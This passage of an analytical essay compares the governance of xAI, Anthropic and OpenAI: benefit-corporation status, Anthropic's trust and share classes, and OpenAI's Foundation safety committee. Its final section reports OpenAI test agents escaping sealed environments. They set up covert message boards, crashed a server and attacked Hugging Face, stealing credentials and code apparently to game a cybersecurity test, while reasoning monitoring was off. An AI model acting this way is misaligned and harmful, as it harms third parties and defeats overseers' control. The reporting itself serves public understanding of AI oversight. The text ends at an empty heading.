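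If xAI followed Nevada's rule that two-thirds of every class of shares must agree, its main investors must have approved the change. The state did not review the decision, and the people the company was supposed to benefit had no say. Under Nevada law, shareholders who object when a company becomes a benefit corporation can make it buy their shares at market value, but the section on giving up that status does not give the same right to those who invested because of the purpose.

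That section does not require a public announcement either. The amendment was filed with the state, and for more than a year hardly anyone seems to have looked at it. Reports by CNBC and the legal advocacy group LASST made it public on 25 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute links to those reports and describes the change as quiet.

Meanwhile, xAI kept claiming in court to be a benefit corporation. In November 2024, six months after that status had ended, it joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose, through xAI's *First Amended Complaint* (2024). The title page of xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 May, still calls the company "a Nevada benefit corporation". The complaint also lists having AI developed "in a safe and responsible manner" as one aim of the suit.

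A court order partly explains why the lawyers repeated the claim that xAI was a public benefit corporation in their May 2025 complaint. The order limited which parts of the complaint they could rewrite, so they carried over most of the old text. It does not explain why they made the claim in the first place, but they may not have known it was wrong. OpenAI's lawyers do not seem to have known either. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) also described xAI as a public benefit corporation, although it had a strong incentive to embarrass its opponent. Three days after the news broke, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a separate case against a former engineer described the company only as "a Nevada corporation".

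xAI has changed owners twice since. In March 2025 it combined with X, Musk's social network, under a new holding company, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought it at a valuation of $250 billion. That May, Musk announced that xAI would no longer exist as a separate company. SpaceX's AI business now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, and its terms of service name a Nevada limited liability company. Nevada law defines a benefit corporation as a type of corporation, so this entity would have to change its legal form to regain that status.

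The parent company, SpaceX, shows no sign of having such a public purpose. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) describes it as a Texas corporation and does not call it a PBC, although Texas offers that form. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the company listed in June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

If xAI had kept its benefit corporation status until 2026, a merger that ended that status would have needed the same two-thirds vote. SpaceX could also have bought the company with its status intact, but as the only shareholder it could then have removed the status at any time. A purpose in a subsidiary's charter lasts only as long as the parent wants it to, unless someone outside the corporate group can object.

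### What makes a purpose hard to remove

Delaware's default of a simple majority is the weakest protection among these examples. A company's certificate can require a larger majority, but Delaware courts generally treat a merger as separate from an amendment. If the higher threshold covers only amendments, a controlling shareholder may be able to remove the purpose by merging the company into an ordinary corporation. Nevada's two-thirds rule expressly covers mergers.

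A higher voting threshold does not help much when the large shareholders all agree, as xAI's presumably did. A special class of shares can give a veto to someone who disagrees. Nevada requires two-thirds of every class to agree, so a company there could issue a separate class of 100 shares to a safety organisation. That organisation could then block the removal of the purpose while owning almost none of the company. A Delaware company would have to write such a veto into its certificate. Anthropic has created a special class of shares for its trust.

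In 2022, Patagonia's owners put all the voting shares, 2% of the company, into a trust set up to protect the company's purpose, and gave the rest to a non-profit. They could do this because one family owned the company and was willing to give it away. A developer that needs billions of dollars from investors would have to persuade them to accept shares that give them much less control.

A social purpose is harder to remove when someone other than the shareholders must consent. A British community interest company cannot become an ordinary company even if every shareholder wants it to. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, secured weaker protection by contract when Unilever bought it in 2000. The agreement created an independent board to guard the company's social mission. Two decades later, the board was still able to defy Unilever, though it lost the dispute over sales in Israel.

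Any lock of this kind also makes a badly written purpose hard to correct. An AI developer that bound itself in 2021 to a particular safety test might need to replace the test a few years later, and a guardian who could veto every change might refuse. It would be safer to let the board strengthen the commitment freely and require the guardian's consent only to weaken it, although the board and the guardian could disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens the commitment.

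A less burdensome protection would be a law requiring a company to announce publicly that it intends to drop its purpose, and to wait 90 days before the change takes effect. This would not have stopped xAI's shareholders from dropping the company's purpose, but employees, customers and officials would have known in 2024 that xAI no longer had a legal duty to consider them. Its opponents in court would not have had to learn of the change from the news.

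## Anthropic: a benefit corporation with a trust

Shareholders who agree can usually remove a company's purpose, as xAI's apparently did. Anthropic has tried to make this harder by giving trustees with no financial stake in the company a special share that lets them choose most of the board. It has also given its seven co-founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes. These arrangements protect the company well from outside investors, but are less useful if the trustees and the founders disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

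### The trust before the listing

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. It explained that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) gave its directors "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of deploying an AI system, but did not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. It created the trust to fill that gap. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust would elect first one, then two, then three of the company's five directors as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain decisions that could materially affect the business.

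By 2026 the board had seven seats, four of which the trust could fill. The trust's appointees first became a majority on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, as the business ethicist Kingston notes. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by the pseudonymous loops (2026). This left three trust appointees and three other directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

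For three years, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust. They knew that some large majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but they did not know exactly how. loops argued that Anthropic should publish the agreement because the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI models. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque.

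*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the agreement with its registration statement four days after that article appeared. The complaint about secrecy is therefore out of date, but it was fair, because Anthropic had been presenting the trust as a safeguard while nobody outside could check how easily someone could remove it.

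### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and its shares closed at $88.91 the next day. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total raised at nearly $120 billion, including a $26 billion private sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of this. It divided its stock into five classes so that it could raise this much without giving investors control.

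| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company that owns the only share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
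| T | The trust, which owns the only share | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers shareholder resolutions and the election of any director the trust does not choose. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep this control. In its filing, Anthropic warned Class A investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a vote.

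The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If no majority of them agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so outside shareholders could decide a question that divides the founders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Together the seven own about a tenth of the company, so they would lose about $40 million in the earlier example of a delay that costs shareholders $400 million. Because they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, each would personally lose little more than $1 million. Personal wealth is therefore a weak reason for them to rush out a single product. They may have stronger reasons, such as wanting to stay ahead of competitors or believing that the world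 is safer if Anthropic leads.

Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their Class N shares give them no say in general votes. Their influence comes from contracts. According to Rijo, Google can tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Anthropic depends on these companies for computing power, as OpenAI depended on Microsoft when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman.

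If a delayed model caused Anthropic to miss a revenue target, the company might also lose funding, so the delay could cost more than the lost sales. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### How the board seats are filled

Anthropic correctly says the trust has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. However, one of those four seats comes with a condition, which the Associated Press explained in its report on the filing.

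| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | The trust | Nobody |
| Fourth, fifth and sixth | Shareholders in a general vote, where the founders have 50.1% | Nobody |
| Seventh | The trust | The board's nominating committee, for both appointment and removal |

The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee. If so, the trust and the founders can each choose three directors freely, but neither can choose the seventh alone. The trust has the better position on the seventh seat because it proposes the candidate. But it cannot appoint someone the founders object to, or remove the seventh director if the founders want them to stay.

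Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. It exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

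Under the 2023 plan, the trust would eventually have elected three of five directors, or 60% of the board. It now elects three of seven on its own, or 43%. Anthropic can fairly reply that choosing the seventh director jointly makes that person more likely to have both sides' confidence, and that it also prevents the founders from installing an ally. Still, the trust's inability to elect a majority on its own could decide the outcome of a dispute about safety.

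The trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose their successors by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. Four of the five positions were filled when Anthropic listed. Lichtenberg names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

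Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The list of trustees supports his view, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, a field in which Anthropic says the trust should have expertise. Trustees who cannot judge test results have to rely on someone who can, and many of the people best placed to explain the results work for Anthropic. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees come from a wide range of fields, hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. It may be hard to find people who know the technology as well as Anthropic's staff do and have no ties to any AI company.

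### If the trustees thought a release was unsafe

Suppose Anthropic's engineers want more time to test a new model and the trustees agree, but management wants to release it next week. All seven board seats are full.

The trustees first have to find out about the disagreement. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required the company to warn the trust before some actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. That rule does not obviously cover an ordinary product release. The trustees would more likely hear about the problem from the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members in October, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, both came from the trust.

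The trustees could then advise management to wait. If management refused, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to put the release to a vote. The board can overrule management, and if all four directors chosen by the trust opposed the release, the board would reject it four to three.

However, these directors do not have to follow the trustees' instructions. Each has the balancing duty that Delaware gives every PBC director, and each might honestly conclude that the model should be released. If one of the four votes with management, the board approves the release by four votes to three.

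The trustees' options then depend on which seat that director holds. They can remove anyone in their three unconditional seats and appoint someone who agrees with them. But if the director holds the seventh seat, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent, and founders who want the release have no reason to give it. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, similarly told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with directors must go through the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority".

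Replacing a director also takes time, and management wants to release the model in a week. The trust could probably act within days if it had a willing candidate ready, but it left Kreps's seat empty for about five months. Removing a director without a replacement would only tie the vote at three to three. If the new charter still lets the chief executive break ties, Dario Amodei would decide. The trustees' power is much better suited to changing how the company approves releases than to stopping one in progress.

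The founders could also try to change the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can overrule it if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose the shares, so someone who quit in protest and joined another AI company would no longer have a vote.

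Giving employees a say protects the trust, because the founders cannot overrule it alone. The employees closest to the test results may also be the most worried about the release. But many employees own ordinary stock, and they work for the founders. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff sided with their chief executive against the board within days. Trustees who remember that might back down before anyone calls a vote.

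This also weakens Fried and Reiter's argument that investors could restrain the trust by removing its guardians. Now that the founders have most of the general votes and the largest business partners have almost none, investors would find it very hard to act without the founders. So the founders and employees, rather than outside investors, would largely decide how much profit the trustees may give up for safety.

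The trustees could also make their objection public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware requires. An annual report would come too late to stop a release next week, but the trustees could speak to the press or resign at any time, and either would embarrass a company that markets itself as cautious.

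The trust is stronger as a defence of the company's legal purpose. The founders have enough votes to approve a charter amendment giving up PBC status, but the trust chooses most of the directors who would have to propose it. An outside investor who wanted to turn Anthropic into an ordinary company would need both groups to cooperate, whereas xAI only needed its shareholders to agree.

Power will shift towards the trust once enough founders have left. According to KSL, the Class F share will then disappear, and the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. Shareholders will be able to replace only part of the board in any year, which will slow a hostile bidder. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. If someone who did not care about the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

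### Warnings to investors

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies say this in a document meant to sell shares, but Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions these risks only briefly and treats keeping AI systems under control as a fairly ordinary problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

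He also reports that the business plan depends on using AI to develop better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Many safety researchers consider this process especially dangerous, because each new system could be harder for people to check than the last. If Anthropic is right about its competitors, slowing this work down for safety could threaten the whole business, and the trustees would have to weigh much more than the delay of one product.

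Securities law explains most of the warnings, because investors can sue a company for leaving out important risks. An ordinary company with the same products would have good reason to write much of the same text.

The prospectus cover states the balancing duty because Anthropic is a PBC, but the PBC form doesn't explain the warnings. The warnings also did Anthropic little harm, since investors still bought every share it offered. The filing is therefore better evidence of what the company may do than of what it will do.

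### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic would not let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. It had threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain if the company refused.

Anthropic held out, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned it under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

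The refusal is better evidence that the company is willing to lose money than its warnings to investors are, because it knew about the threat before it refused. It stood to lose its military business, and a government blacklist can also drive away private customers that hold defence contracts. The political risk continued after the court's ruling. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) mentioned it in the headline of their report on the company's stock market filing in October, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

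The governance structure explains little of the decision. The founders did not yet have their special share, and Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed the plan to give them to the founders. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April. The decision did not require PBC status either, because an ordinary board can also turn down a customer if it has a rational business reason.

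Anthropic had commercial reasons to refuse. It sells itself as the careful AI company, so customers and researchers who chose it for that might have left if it had given in. A weapon that failed because of an unreliable model could also have damaged the company badly. But Anthropic could not have known that the benefits of refusing would outweigh the harm from angering the American government, and managers who cared only about profit might well have signed. Its leaders most likely believed in the two limits and also thought the business could survive defending them.

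Some people who want AI companies to be careful may still side with the Pentagon on who should decide, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not Anthropic's founders or trustees. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a supplier is free to decline work it considers dangerous, and that the government could have bought from someone else without punishing the company. The court's finding of retaliation supports the second point but does not settle whether the two limits were right.

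### The training delay

On 30 November 2026, ten days after the share offering closed, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller experiments would continue.

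At the same time, he announced that Anthropic would delay the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42 days that Anthropic gave up. Such a gap is to be expected when one company pauses one part of its work, because its researchers keep running smaller experiments and its competitors keep training their own models.

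That estimate is a serious objection if the aim is to give society more time to prepare, but less so if the aim is to secure the next model before it exists. Better protection against theft could prevent a great deal of harm even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The value of the six weeks therefore depends mainly on what Anthropic does with them, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

The cost of the delay is also hard to judge. Zinner reports that Anthropic's contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. That is about $8 billion every six weeks. The delay wastes only a fraction of this, because Anthropic can use the same computers for smaller experiments and for serving customers. It may lose more in sales if a competitor releases a better model first. With $117 billion in new money, the company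 can afford either loss for a while.

In October Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The November delay counts somewhat against that reading, because Anthropic did not wait for its competitors. But a six-week delay is much weaker than a commitment to stop if a model proves dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had weakened or abandoned its earlier promise to pause alone.

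The founders' control is the most plausible structural explanation for the timing. Amodei could announce the delay less than two weeks after the listing, knowing that unhappy shareholders could not replace him or outvote the founders. Danone's chief executive had no such protection when his results disappointed investors. There is no public sign that the trustees asked for the delay.

The legal form probably mattered less, because an ordinary board could easily defend the same decision. Thieves who stole an unreleased model could destroy much of its commercial value, and a model that helped criminals could bring lawsuits and regulation. A company that cared only about its shareholders might have accepted a short delay for those reasons.

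A longer delay would be a harder test. If the security work is unfinished in January and a competitor has just released a better model, the founders must choose whether to keep waiting. If they stop waiting, the trustees will have to decide how to respond.

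## OpenAI: a benefit corporation under a non-profit

A committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI can stop a release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do themselves, although they can replace directors. OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must also ignore profit when making decisions about safety, which Delaware law does not require of PBCs in general. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured both terms in October 2025. Nine months later, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into another company's computers.

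### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

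The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of advocates and a former OpenAI employee, says that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern and that Microsoft's licence excluded AGI. The board could therefore have decided not to sell AGI, even though it would be the company's most valuable invention.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but explaining little more. Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. One of the signatories was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director three days earlier. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

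No law forced the board to reinstate Altman, and OpenAI had told investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". But keeping him out would have left the company with almost no staff, and the directors had not given employees a reason to stay.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and in March 2024 WilmerHale concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about the safety of a product. Holding back one model for a month would affect the staff much less than losing their chief executive, so fewer of them would have reason to revolt.

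The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. That is a fair account of how that month's boardroom dispute turned out. But the non-profit kept legal control of the business, which gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in what OpenAI did next.

### How two attorneys general changed the plan

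In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control" the business. The non-profit would have hired its own staff and pursued charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but it would have had no more power over the PBC than any other minority shareholder.

An ordinary company can usually make a change like this if its shareholders agree. A charity has no shareholders, so state attorneys general make sure that its directors use its assets for its stated purpose. California's charity law also covers non-profits from other states that do business there. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a non-profit is supposed to benefit. In OpenAI's case that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*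 (2025). The attorney general can sue a Delaware charity's directors on behalf of the public, who cannot themselves sue a PBC's directors for neglecting their interests.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened her review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, a change that Jennings's office attributes partly to "engagement and prompting" from her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

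In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was and would remain "fully compliant with its legal obligations", and that many of its critics' arguments would fail under a fair account of the facts.

In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) quotes the attorneys general's promise to enforce that requirement. The following month, they agreed not to object to a revised restructuring in return for 20 commitments. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

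| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The non-profit | The PBC's board, with no special role for the non-profit | The PBC's board, which the non-profit appoints; the non-profit can veto safety decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No; directors would at best balance the two | Yes for safety and security; otherwise no |
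| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Who governs AGI | The non-profit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the same veto |

The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was harsher, saying that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, did give up the profits above the cap and the right to decide what happens to AGI. Both would matter most if OpenAI succeeded far beyond expectations.

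### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the terms. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.

Shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%, which left 47% for everyone else. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders could not then have removed a director whom the Foundation supported without Microsoft's votes. The Foundation would also choose the replacement.

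The Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee could only make recommendations when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, and Altman was one of its members. It is now a committee of the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

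The PBC's certificate of incorporation must also require its directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", when they deal with safety and security.

The remaining terms help the state monitor the PBC. Its senior managers meet with Bonta's office at least every quarter, and it must publish an annual report on its mission. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the PBC's mission or give up its right to appoint directors. By contrast, when xAI dropped its benefit corporation status in 2024, the public didn't find out for more than a year.

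### Leaving profit out

Delaware's ordinary balancing duty lets directors decide how much weight to give shareholders' financial interests. But in the earlier delay example, OpenAI's directors could not give the shareholders' $400 million loss any weight. If they think the delay is better for humanity, they have to wait.

The directors could still find reasons to release the product. The mission is to benefit humanity, so they can count the good a model does as well as the harm. If they believed that earlier access would be worth $3 billion to patients and other users, the mission alone would favour release. They could also argue that OpenAI needs the income to pay for safety research, or that a less careful competitor will take the lead if OpenAI waits. In both arguments, commercial success is a means to the mission. A court would probably struggle to reject either argument if the directors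 sincerely believed it.

The rule also covers only "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. A decision to release a model surely counts. Lobbying against a safety law may not, and Not For Private Gain regrets that the agreement doesn't mention it. Large contracts may not count either. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed, as part of the restructuring, to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Directors would normally treat that as a business decision, but bills that large make every later delay harder to afford.

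Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profits at Tufts University, makes a different objection. The mission itself does not mention safety, and he told Fortune (2026) that this means it "will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The separate clause on safety and security answers much of this objection, because it sets out when directors must put the mission first. His objection is stronger when it comes to judging the result, because a benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than, say, whether a test was completed.

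The enforcement rules may be a bigger improvement than the duty. Shareholders of an ordinary PBC rarely have a financial reason to sue over a neglected public benefit. An attorney general can act without owning shares if the Foundation's directors let the PBC put profit before safety. Bonta can also go to court in San Francisco if OpenAI breaks the memorandum.

### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors therefore belongs mostly to those directors themselves.

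The overlap should harm safety less than critics fear, because the directors must put the mission first on both boards. On other matters, the same person must balance profit against the mission on one board and serve only the mission on the other. The memorandum requires annual training on how to keep the two roles apart, but training will not remove directors' reluctance to overrule decisions they have just approved.

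The heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the two boards in July 2026. Both banks are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to OpenAI's plans to list its shares. In a review of the agreement's first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

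The website *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its promises, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. These ties do not prove that any director made a bad decision about safety. But the PBC's board decides which of its own members count as independent, so outsiders have little assurance that those directors really are independent.

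In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) until 2021, to its board and safety committee. He also attends the PBC's board meetings without a vote. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board. His appointment met the requirement for a second such director about six weeks before the deadline.

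*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move, but he is an unlikely choice for a board that wants to avoid conflict. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to make that risk acceptable. He and Kolter can judge technical evidence for themselves, which Anthropic's trustees may find harder.

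But the committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". If the committee relies on the PBC's staff to tell it what needs attention, it may not hear about problems they miss or play down.

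### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it more shares only if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

The effect on a single release is probably small. The Foundation's 26% stake implied a value of roughly $500 billion for the company in October 2025, so the $400 million that shareholders lose in the delay example is less than 0.1% of its value. If the shares grew about 16.6% a year, the rate needed for a tenfold rise over 15 years, they would make up the loss in about two days. The Foundation would lose more directly through its 26% stake, which would bear $104 million of the loss.

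The danger would be greater near the deadline in 2040. If the shares were then worth nine and a half times their original value, one successful product could decide whether the Foundation received a very large sum or nothing. The safety committee is not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, but its directors could easily persuade themselves that more money for the Foundation means more good for humanity.

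### Musk v. Altman

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it money in its early years. He later sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming they had taken his money and then abandoned the non-profit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, ArcaMax reported, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises or whether the 2025 restructuring served the mission.

It did remove an obstacle to a stock market listing, and OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork the following month, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Critics now depended more on the attorneys general. In May, a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets and to examine whether its board was independent enough.

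The trial also produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay "two times" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before a final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. Anthropic's trust has not publicly done as much about a release. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays sacrificed much profit.

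### The attack on Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models by running many agents in environments it believed were sealed. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, agents began exchanging messages on 12 May on an improvised board that they should not have been able to create. A team at OpenAI noticed this but did not see its significance.

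On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The repair happened to wipe the message board, but the agents soon found another way to communicate.

About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over about two and a half days, they ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR, an independent evaluator, thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. OpenAI's system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests. About a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public, OpenAI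 realised that its own models were responsible.

The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. Its wider right to approve the PBC's actions on safety might have helped, since restarting the tests on 7 July was arguably such an action. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked the committee to approve the restart or told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

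The mission-only rule has a similar gap. It binds directors, but employees apparently decided to let the tests continue. Directors can affect such decisions only by making rules in advance. If OpenAI had required staff to stop a test at the first sign that agents had escaped, and to get the committee's approval before restarting it, the tests would have stopped by 27 June.

OpenAI's written safety rules were not much help. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough, dated from April 2025 and didn't mention the committee's new powers. It also had no safeguards for models with the most dangerous level of hacking ability, because OpenAI had planned to add them before building such a model. In August the company said its next model, Astra, might have reached that level. It paused some of its training and testing and promised to update the framework.

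Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. "Potentially" is appropriate, because directors who cared only about humanity could also have failed to notice what was happening. Showing a breach would require evidence that the directors considered profit when making a safety decision, or left such decisions to people who did.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

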